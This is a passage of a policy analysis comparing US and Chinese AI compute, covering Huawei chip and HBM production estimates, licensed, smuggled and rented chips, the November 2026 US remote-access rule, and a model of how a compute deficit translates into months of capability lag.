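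Prices support the conclusion that memory is scarce. Huawei's price for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, which Reuters' sources link to the cost of HBM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. In that report, a Shenzhen broker said that the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The 950DT needs four stacks of HBM. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers, but the price rises that Reuters found are consistent with its account.

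This calculation requires checking whether each source counts dies or chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a 2026 target of up to 1.6 million dies, including some already in stock. With two dies in each chip, that is up to 800,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's 1.5 million.

### The 4 per cent estimate

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) said that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. The figures come from McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. McGuire took chip speeds from the two companies' roadmaps and multiplied them by two assumed figures for Huawei's chip output.

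Anthropic used the figures from McGuire's more generous scenario, in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. McGuire called this scenario "aggressive" and meant it to show that Huawei would stay far behind even with implausibly high production. His median scenario has half as many chips, and puts Huawei at under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027. Anthropic's paper presents the higher figures as a plain forecast and doesn't mention the lower ones.

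Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject because it competes with Chinese labs, and it uses its paper to ask Washington to tighten chip controls, close off overseas data centres and act against distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating the controls. A large hardware gap supports Anthropic's claim that the controls work, but here Anthropic chose the scenario with the smaller gap.

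McGuire was also arguing against selling Nvidia's H200 to China, but other estimates are at least as unfavorable to Huawei. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that compares Huawei's production with all US production.

| Estimate | Huawei's 2026 output | Share in 2026 | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, aggressive | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia | 2% in 2027 |
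| McGuire, median | 1 million chips | Under 3% of Nvidia | 1% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million chips | Under 4% of Nvidia | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 chips | About 0.5% of Nvidia | About 1% in 2028 |
| Institute for Progress | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 1–2% of the US | – |

These estimates agree on the scale of the gap but differ on how much Huawei makes. One B300 equals about 2.5 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents is about 350,000 B300-equivalents, more than twice the Institute for Progress's highest figure. Within Epoch AI's margin of error, Huawei's output could be as much as 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

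They also share the weakness of using rated speeds. DeepSeek found that the 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100, although its rated speed is about 80 per cent as high, according to McGuire. If all Ascends fell short by the same proportion, Epoch AI's 3.8 per cent would fall to 2.9 per cent.

Leaving out other companies matters less. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, a Beijing designer, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but it needs the same scarce wafers and HBM as Huawei. McGuire estimates that 300,000 Cambricon chips would have added only 12 per cent to Huawei's output in the aggressive scenario. If the Chinese total included other companies, the US total would also have to include Google's chips, and McGuire estimates that Google's 2025 output was worth about a third of Nvidia's.

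The estimate for 2027 needs revising because McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only 950s that year. The 960DT is twice as fast but carries 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT. When HBM limits production, Huawei therefore gets a third less computing power from the same amount of HBM by making 960DTs instead of those 950DTs. Launching the 960DT early could narrow the gap per chip but reduce the total computing power Huawei produces.

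### What holds production back

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest features with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These need more passes than EUV machines to print the same features, and each pass takes time and adds a chance of error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030.

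Huawei nonetheless plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the 950 and the 970, due in 2028, but SMIC's next process should raise density by only about 20 per cent. Most of the improvement must therefore come from larger dies or more of them in each package, which brings back the yield problem that Huawei avoided by shrinking the 950.

Older Ascend chips are poor evidence of what SMIC can make. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies and Korean HBM, and McGuire says TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Huawei obtained those dies through a shell company. The 910C accounts for more than a third of Huawei's estimated output in 2026. Once the foreign HBM runs out, Huawei will have to replace the 910C with chips that use Chinese or newly smuggled memory.

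Chinese HBM production is growing fast from a very low base. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028.

The total gap shrinks much less, because Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times with its newer chips. Multiplying this by the gap in memory supply gives a total gap of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei, if it used only Chinese HBM, would then produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Its share in 2028 would be 3.2 per cent measured by total memory bandwidth, which matters more for some work. By then, weak chips would hold Huawei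 back almost as much as scarce memory.

Sources disagree about the quality of Chinese HBM. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind and says CXMT is shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, two years after SK Hynix. Epoch AI puts the gap at two generations. The November report that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory is evidence against Futurum Group's view, at least on quantity. Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, reports that Huawei will present a conference paper on its own advanced HBM design in February 2027, but this is not evidence of mass production.

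Both problems stem from manufacturing equipment. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made EUV machines until after 2030. Export controls also cover some of the tools that cut and fill the holes for the vertical wiring in HBM stacks.

Huawei's main way to compensate for the lack of EUV is to stack two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China can still import most of the tools for bonding the layers together. But both layers have to work. If the factory couldn't test 400-square-millimetre dies before bonding them, and each had a 35 per cent yield, only 12 per cent of the pairs would work. Huawei is starting with phone chips and plans the first stacked Ascend chip for 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028, with much denser layers than Huawei's.

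Software affects how much of a chip's rated speed customers get. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which is about twelve years older than Huawei's counterpart, CANN. Blablová and Rahman report that developers have often described CANN as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei built the Ascend 950 to support CUDA's style of programming, and Chinese labs that are short of Nvidia chips have good reason to help improve CANN. Epoch AI thinks this could make Ascends more competitive than their specifications suggest, but still considers CANN years behind CUDA.

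### Separate lags for separate layers

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. That is a reasonable figure for finished chips, but it averages some much shorter and longer lags. The table gives the date of a milestone in each layer.

| Layer | Chinese milestone | Leader's date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Ascend chip with 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, 2026 | Nvidia: 2024 for 4-bit, 2022 for 8-bit | 2–4 years |
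| Finished chip | 960DT matches the H100's 8-bit speed, early 2027 | 2022 | 4–5 years |
| Manufacture | 7 nm-class AI chips, 2026 | Nvidia's last 7 nm AI chip, 2020 | About 6 years |
| Memory | HBM3E or its equivalent, 2026 to 2028 | SK Hynix, 2024 | 2–4 years |
| Equipment | EUV machine in production, after 2030 | TSMC's first EUV production, 2019 | More than 11 years |

The rows for finished chips and equipment depend on plans and forecasts, and the later date for memory is Epoch AI's reading of Huawei's roadmap. The design lag is the hardest to separate from the other lags because designers can only use the manufacturing process available to them. One comparison suggests the design lag is short. Huawei's 910B and Nvidia's A100 are both 7 nm chips rated at 400 watts, and the 910B, which came out two years later, is about 20 per cent faster.

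### The case that China is close

ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that "China is right behind us" and, at another time, that it was "nanoseconds behind". Like other chip sellers, Huang had a commercial reason to say so. Nvidia once had 90 per cent of the Chinese market, and Huang has since said that its share fell to zero.

The claim had some support in the data. Blablová and Rahman found that in 16-bit arithmetic the best Chinese chips were about ten times slower than the best Western ones in 2018 and three times slower in 2025. Memory bandwidth was growing by 24 per cent a year in China and 13 per cent elsewhere, and they thought the next generation of chips might bring parity in bandwidth. They still concluded that China would stay at least one generation behind, because SMIC could not make enough good chips and Huawei's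 CANN software made them hard to use. China has so far stayed behind as they predicted, but they were too hopeful about bandwidth. The 950DT has half as much as the B300 and less than a fifth as much as Rubin. Huang's remark is much more accurate about chip design than about total output, because Huawei's chips are slower and it makes fewer of them.

A second argument is that Huawei can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in this area. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of Huawei's 910C systems are in use. If each has 384 chips, they add up to about 290,000 H100-equivalents.

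Larger systems help with models that are too big for a few chips, but they don't increase the number of chips. An 8,192-chip SuperPoD has the same rated 4-bit speed as 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The 240,000 chips that Chinese HBM can support in 2026 would fill 29 SuperPoDs, with the combined speed of about 36,000 B300s, or a little over two days of Nvidia's production. Even if better networking doubled the useful work from every Ascend and gave Nvidia no benefit, Huawei's share of output would rise only from about 4 per cent to 8.

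Cheap electricity helps China to run inefficient chips, and Rhodium Group finds that energy supply and transmission are the main constraint on new data centres outside China. But electricity doesn't help China make more chips, so it changes the comparison only if American customers lack the power to run theirs. More than 60 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 chips would have to sit idle for Huawei's output that year to equal even a tenth of the rest.

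The Chinese state can guarantee demand and direct money to weak points in the supply chain. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network that pools computing power and a leading group that channels research funds to "bottleneck technologies". But Huawei already has enough customers in 2026, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has admitted supply can't keep up. When supply is fixed, extra demand mostly raises prices, as it has for the 950DT.

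Over several years, state support could do more, because it can pay for the memory factories that Huawei needs. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Chinese firms devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is at least 13 times its estimated output in 2026 but still less than Nvidia's output in 2026.

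## Measuring the compute Chinese labs can use

According to Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates cited by the Hudson Institute, US companies will produce 43 to 111 times as much AI computing power as Huawei in 2026. But by most estimates, US developers can use only five to eight times as much compute as Chinese developers. This gap is smaller because labs run on chips they have collected over several years, and because Chinese labs get much of their compute from chips made outside China. Blablová and Rahman found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia chips.

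A Chinese lab can use chips made in China, chips imported under licence, smuggled chips, and chips it rents in data centres abroad. These are hard to add up because some estimates cover one year's acquisitions and others cover everything installed, and many ignore differences in chip speed. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one. The projection understates China's position by leaving out smuggled and rented chips. It also counts slow chips the same as fast ones, which overstates China's position because about 1.9 million of its chips were Nvidia H20s or similar models. An H20 does roughly 15 per cent as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so 1.9 million of them are equivalent to fewer than 300,000 H100s.

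### Licensed imports

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had approved the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in the congressional figures. If all of them were H200s, which are about as fast as H100s in raw arithmetic, they would have the computing power of about 350,000 B300s, as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

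A US official testified that very few of those chips had arrived by July. Nvidia apparently didn't expect quick sales, since its outlook for the first quarter of fiscal 2027 excluded all data-centre computing revenue from China, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026).

Both governments have reasons to hold deliveries back. On the US side, IFP reports that applicants must certify that a sale to China won't lengthen waiting times for US customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise make their chips. The vetting has also become a political problem. *The New York Times* found that the department had cleared H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose registered address was empty. On the Chinese side, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes Beijing as trying to forgo US chips to build up its own industry. That policy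 leaves Chinese labs with less compute now, and it is one reason not to assume that a US approval will lead to a delivery.

H200s would help Chinese labs a great deal if the labs received them. IFP estimated that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are 1.5 times as good as the H200 for training and about level with it for many inference jobs. With H200s, Chinese labs could therefore build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50 per cent more money. Blackwell's advantage could grow as developers learn to train with its low-precision arithmetic, which IFP had not yet seen anyone do at scale.

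### Smuggled chips

Nobody publishes a count of smuggled chips, so every figure is an estimate with a wide margin of error. In a 2026 estimate, Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, put one year's total at about 20,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 2,000 to 100,000. The central figure is roughly a tenth of what Chinese firms acquired that year, so their total was about 200,000. If the 180,000 from other sources stayed fixed, smuggling would make up 1 per cent of the total at the low end of the interval and 36 per cent at the high end.

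Trade records are one way to estimate such a figure. China and Malaysia each record the goods that pass between them, and the two records should roughly match. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. To convert the $3.2 billion difference into chips, an analyst has to assume how much of it was AI servers and what they cost per chip. If it was all AI servers, at $40,000 per H100, the difference comes to 80,000 H100s, or 32,000 B300-equivalents, over two years. The estimate would be higher if the servers were cheaper or the chips newer, and lower if the discrepancy had an innocent explanation, such as the two customs services classifying the same goods differently.

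Epoch AI's estimate for all routes is much larger, at about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*. That is about 260,000 B300-equivalents, or nearly 90,000 a year if spread evenly over the roughly three years since the first broad controls. This yearly rate is close to the top of Grunewald's interval for a single year. On the assumptions above, the Malaysian discrepancy explains only about an eighth of Epoch AI's total, so most of the estimate must rest on other evidence.

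SemiAnalysis's estimate is higher still. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would power about 1.1 million H100s, if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Their figure dates from late 2026, so another year of smuggling could account for some of the difference from Epoch AI's.

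One criminal case could change the estimates for rental and smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, arranged at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments, and the US Justice Department is investigating whether the chips ultimately reached China. The chips count as rented if they stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese firms rented them, and as smuggled if they went to China. China's total would be the same either way, but new US rules can cut off rented chips much more easily than chips already in China.

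### Adding up the sources

Rental supplies about a quarter of China's total AI compute, according to IFP research cited in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*. Epoch AI puts the share from smuggled chips at a third. If that is also a share of the total, smuggling and rental together provide 58 per cent of China's compute. But it may refer only to machines inside China. Smuggled chips would then be a third of the remaining three quarters, or a quarter of the total, and smuggling and rental would together provide half. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) gives a similar combined figure of almost half.

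| Source | B300-equivalents | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 62,000–160,000 (IFP) or about 350,000 (Epoch AI) | Huawei's output in 2026 |
| Imported under licence | Up to about 350,000 | US approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, with few deliveries by July |
| Smuggled | About 20,000, with a 90% interval of 2,000–100,000 (Grunewald) | One year |
| Smuggled | About 260,000 (Epoch AI) | Everything through 2025 |
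| Rented abroad | About a quarter of China's total (IFP) | All compute in use |

The rows can't be added together because they mix annual flows with accumulated stocks, but they show which uncertainties matter most. Moving from the middle to the top of Grunewald's interval would add 80,000 B300-equivalents to a year's supply. Delivering all the licensed chips would add as many as 350,000, and their delivery depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing that could change within weeks.

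### What the largest labs have

According to a projection from early December 2026, the five largest US developers will average ten times the compute of the five largest Chinese developers at the end of the year, and the US as a whole will have about eight times as much as China. OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 1.8 million B300-equivalents, five times as much as ByteDance's model-building team, Seed (about 360,000), and 36 times as much as DeepSeek (about 50,000).

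Other national estimates are close to eight to one. In November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the US had roughly seven times China's capacity, and one Rhodium Group scenario starts from a ratio of six to one. These estimates may share some underlying data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent counts would be. The lab figures are less reliable than the national ones, and they also depend on what counts as a lab's compute, since ByteDance and Alibaba need chips for shopping, video and cloud customers as well as for building models.

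Chinese labs vary widely around the ten-to-one average. Seed has about seven times as much compute as DeepSeek, so a forecast about "Chinese labs" could be right for one and badly wrong for the other. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November DeepSeek started cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for free users to save computing power.

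These totals also leave out some of the compute that runs Chinese models. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that US-built infrastructure gives those models a way to spread. When an American cloud company serves a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek gains users without needing chips to serve them. But DeepSeek can't use the cloud company's chips to train its next model, so they don't belong in an estimate of the compute the lab can use.

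### How rental helps ByteDance

Seed's 360,000 B300-equivalents roughly equal Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026, and are more than twice IFP's highest estimate. ByteDance has to share Huawei's chips with other Chinese buyers, so it is very unlikely to have reached that level without a lot of foreign hardware.

ByteDance can rent Nvidia systems abroad that someone else has already built and powered. It doesn't need an import licence for chips that stay outside China, and it doesn't need Huawei to obtain more memory. ByteDance and Alibaba have both used data centres across Southeast Asia to train their models.

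The gap depends heavily on how much of its compute Seed rents. If Seed rents a quarter, the share for China as a whole, losing that compute would leave it with 270,000 B300-equivalents and widen OpenAI's lead from five times to almost seven. If Seed rents half, the lead would double to ten times. OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek would barely change if DeepSeek rents little. A ban on renting could therefore hurt Seed, which has the most compute of the Chinese labs, more than DeepSeek, which has the least.

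### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule against this kind of rental on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. The bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will decide applications case by case, so this is not a ban. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. A centre that was already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence,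 or it may face restrictions on future chip shipments.

The threshold for "significant" is low enough that any serious training operation would exceed it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. A B300 does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which makes 54,000 units, so about 220 of them, or roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, reach the threshold. The limit applies to linked data centres together as well as to single sites.

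The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos people see. ByteDance needs such systems outside China for TikTok, so some of its foreign capacity may not need a licence. An outsider counting chips in a ByteDance data centre couldn't tell which chips are used to recommend videos and which are used to train a model.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to US-owned companies are exempt if the sender reports them. Days later the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist, according to Rhodium Group.

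*The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* argues that the rule licenses the hardware but not its rental, like a law that covers the sale of printing presses but not who can use them. This is right about the legal mechanism. The rule depends heavily on what an exporter knows about a data centre's customers, and it has less effect on an operator that already has its chips and doesn't plan to buy more. But the rule goes further than the comparison suggests, because existing operators also have to apply, and a cloud company that can't buy Nvidia's next generation of chips won't stay competitive for long. The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by letting the department license remote access directly. The House passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not yet passed it.

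It's too early to measure the effect of the US data-center chip rule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Chinese developers face a sudden clampdown by both the US government and US labs at once, which will make the rule's effect hard to isolate. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

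Two scenarios from Rhodium Group are the best available guide to the size of the effect. They compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington makes a deal that sends Chinese rental through large US cloud companies | 7 times | 3 or 5 times |
| Washington enforces limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws H200 licences | 12 times | 5 or 17 times |

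If the US total is the same in both scenarios, Chinese firms would have about two fifths less compute in 2027 under strict enforcement than they would otherwise. That is roughly the reduction to expect if smuggled and rented chips supply almost half of their compute now. The two figures for 2030 in each row depend on how fast China expands its own chip production, which matters far more under strict enforcement because Chinese firms would have few other sources of compute. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled outcome between the two scenarios is most likely, so a forecaster probably shouldn't put most of the probability on either row.

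### The size of one training run

A lab's total compute and the compute behind its best model are different quantities. The compute in a training run is

compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × time

A lab with half the chips can therefore match the compute of a rival's training run by training for twice as long, if its chips are as fast and it uses them as efficiently. It can also give the run a larger share of its chips, leaving fewer for experiments and customers. Neither option increases the lab's total computing power.

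Writing for CSIS, Barath Harithas bases his argument about critical mass on this distinction. He accepts that China has much less compute than the United States but thinks the national total is the wrong thing to measure. He asks instead whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one lab to match the largest US runs. The largest US cluster he cites is xAI's in Memphis, which has about 100,000 chips. He thinks China could already match that and might keep up as US clusters grow to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips, or even a million.

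The table uses the December lab figures to check this for individual companies. It treats the chips in each run as H100s and shows the share of the lab's total compute that the run would use.

| Chips in the run | B300-equivalents | OpenAI or Anthropic | ByteDance's Seed | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 2% | 11% | 80% |
| 500,000 | 200,000 | 11% | 56% | 400% |
| 1 million | 400,000 | 22% | 111% | 800% |
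| 3 million | 1.2 million | 67% | 333% | 2,400% |

The argument holds up well for a run of 100,000 chips. Seed could do one with a ninth of its compute, and even DeepSeek could if it paused almost all its other work. Seed is the only Chinese lab in the table that could do a run of 500,000 chips, and it would have to give up more than half its compute for the length of the run. OpenAI could do the same run and keep nearly 90 per cent of its compute for other work. No Chinese lab in the table has enough chips for a run of a million, so several companies would have to pool theirs.

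Harithas expects the state to do that pooling and points to a national computing network that Beijing launched in 2022. But according to CSIS, the network's target for 2025 was just over 300 exaflops, which is only about 75,000 H100s at CSIS's figure of 4 petaflops per chip (more if the Chinese target counts slower, more precise arithmetic). Harithas suspects Beijing may have set the target low to avoid provoking Washington. The December projection doesn't suggest that China's compute is unusually concentrated either. If the largest Chinese labs are ten times behind their US counterparts while the country as a whole is eight times behind, then China's leading labs hold a smaller share of their country's compute than America's do.

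Pooling chips for one training run also requires more than owning them. They constantly exchange results, so they usually need to sit close together on a fast network. China's chips are spread across many companies, include both Nvidia and Huawei designs, and are partly in rented buildings abroad. CSIS reports that Chinese developers are already training across separate data centres, but says that doing this at scale needs breakthroughs in methods that let distant groups of chips work without waiting for one another.

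CSIS says the strategy has a limit. If training runs keep growing at their recent pace, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, and a country can't assemble that many from what CSIS calls a "scrappy patchwork" of smuggled chips, weakened export versions and a small domestic supply. Going by the table, individual Chinese labs would probably hit the limit well before then, at between half a million and a million H100s for Seed and just above 100,000 for DeepSeek. If US labs get more from experiments, or from letting models think for longer, than from ever larger training runs, the limit would matter less, but the difference in total compute would matter more.

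## How a lab with less compute can stay close behind

The largest Chinese developers have about a tenth as much compute as the largest US ones, yet China's best models have trailed by only seven months on average since 2023. Part of the explanation is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls quickly, and that US labs first reached that level when their own training runs were smaller than they are now.

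### The arithmetic of a constant lag

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency, the capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute, grows by a factor a each year, and that the leader's training runs grow by a factor g. A follower L months behind has to match the model the leader trained L months ago. That run used g^(L/12) times less compute than the leader's runs today, and better methods have since made the same result a^(L/12) times cheaper. The follower therefore needs only this share of the leader's current compute:

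1 / (a·g)^(L/12)

Suppose the leader's training compute grows 4.5 times a year (g = 4.5), better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year (a = 3), and the follower is seven months behind (L = 7). The leader's runs were 2.4 times smaller seven months ago, and better methods have since cut the requirement by a further 1.9 times. The follower therefore needs about 4.6 times less compute than the leader uses today.

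Turning the formula round gives the lag of a follower with R times less compute than the leader:

L = 12 × ln R / ln(a·g)

The date doesn't appear in this formula, so a follower whose compute deficit stays the same should stay the same number of months behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively explains the steady capability gap between US and Chinese labs this way. Its author guesses that the overall compute gap between them has not changed much. The guess is weak because few labs disclose their total compute, and the gap in training compute alone has grown somewhat.

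The growth rate of training runs is fairly well known. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates it at five times a year, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. Estimates of *a* vary far more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about 3 by tracking how fast the price of a given benchmark result fell among open models, then dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. This figure is based on the cost of running models, so applying it to training is an assumption. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists it alongside an older Epoch AI estimate, which works out at 2.8, and a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers ten or more possible.

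The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, it finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the compute needed fell. The median across scores is a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The table uses g = 5 throughout.

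| Efficiency gain per year (a) | Source | Compute deficit that fits a 7-month lag | Lag that fits a tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 4.9 times | 10.2 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, high end | 9.8 times | 7.1 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 12.9 times | 6.3 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 27.9 times | 4.8 months |

A tenfold deficit thus implies a lag of five to ten months. The observed average falls inside that range, but this only weakly supports the model because the range is so wide. MIRI's method suits the question in one respect, since a follower cares about how far the compute needed to repeat someone else's work falls. But it would also count distillation and preparation for particular tests as gains in efficiency, so a forecaster who uses MIRI's rates shouldn't make a separate allowance for distillation.

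The lag grows slowly as the compute ratio rises. With a = 3, doubling the ratio adds about three months. Rhodium Group's two scenarios for 2027 give the US a compute lead of seven times or twelve times, and the resulting lags differ by less than two and a half months.

A follower would fall much further behind if its training runs stopped growing, because keeping its compute deficit constant requires them to grow fivefold every year, as the leader's do. If export controls froze a Chinese lab's runs at their present size, better methods would still improve its models, but its lag would grow by about seven months a year.

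A slowdown on both sides would lengthen the lag too. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, and training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. If both countries' runs eventually grew at 2.5 times a year, a tenfold deficit would mean a lag of almost 14 months instead of ten. The follower would be no weaker relative to the leader, but the leader would have passed the follower's level longer ago.

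### Cheaper training helps the leader too

Falling training costs don't necessarily mean that the follower will catch up, though people often assume they do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their account, hardware determines how many computing operations a training budget buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. An improvement in either has two simultaneous effects.

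Falling training costs have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper. Training a program to classify images from a standard collection, ImageNet, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. For example, a large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability, a mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford it. But the investor has moved on to another capability by the time the company catches up. Old capabilities can therefore spread to everyone while the gap between competitors stays the same.

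Pilz and colleagues write that followers do catch up when performance nears a ceiling, because the leader then gains little from further efficiency while the others keep improving. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that a bigger budget barely improved them. Performance on ordinary requests, as judged by Arena's voters, may be close to such a ceiling.

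However, a leader that increases its training budget faster than its rivals extends its lead even if everyone uses the same methods. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4 in 2023.

### Three assumptions that can fail

The formula depends on three assumptions that are not quite true: that methods spread freely, that one training run represents a lab's whole research budget, and that both sides train for the same purpose.

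Some ideas spread very fast. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and its speculative figure for OpenAI's o1 is ten times as high. At a = 3, four months of progress should have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.4. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, others could copy it without repeating the search for it.

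A copy can also perform worse than the original. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with perhaps half the compute. The team's version scored about 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need time to train a model with it, which Epoch AI estimates at around three months.

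Secrecy slows the spread of new methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture and training methods in 2019 but almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader's efficiency improved fourfold a year and the follower's only threefold, the lag would grow by more than a month each year even if the ratio of their compute stayed constant.

Scale also matters, because a method may save a large lab more than a small one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an invented example in which a new algorithm is worth a factor of two in a tiny run and a factor of 1,000 in one the size of GPT-4's. It also reports a 2025 paper's thesis that a handful of such methods account for most measured progress in language-model training. The research described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that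 the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, which also favours the lab with more chips.

DeepSeek's figures show that a single training run can be a poor guide to a lab's total computing power. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, says that V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By a standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, the training run took about 10^25 operations. The 50,000 B300-equivalents projected for DeepSeek at the end of 2026 could complete it in two to three days, running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations and would take the same machines almost four months.

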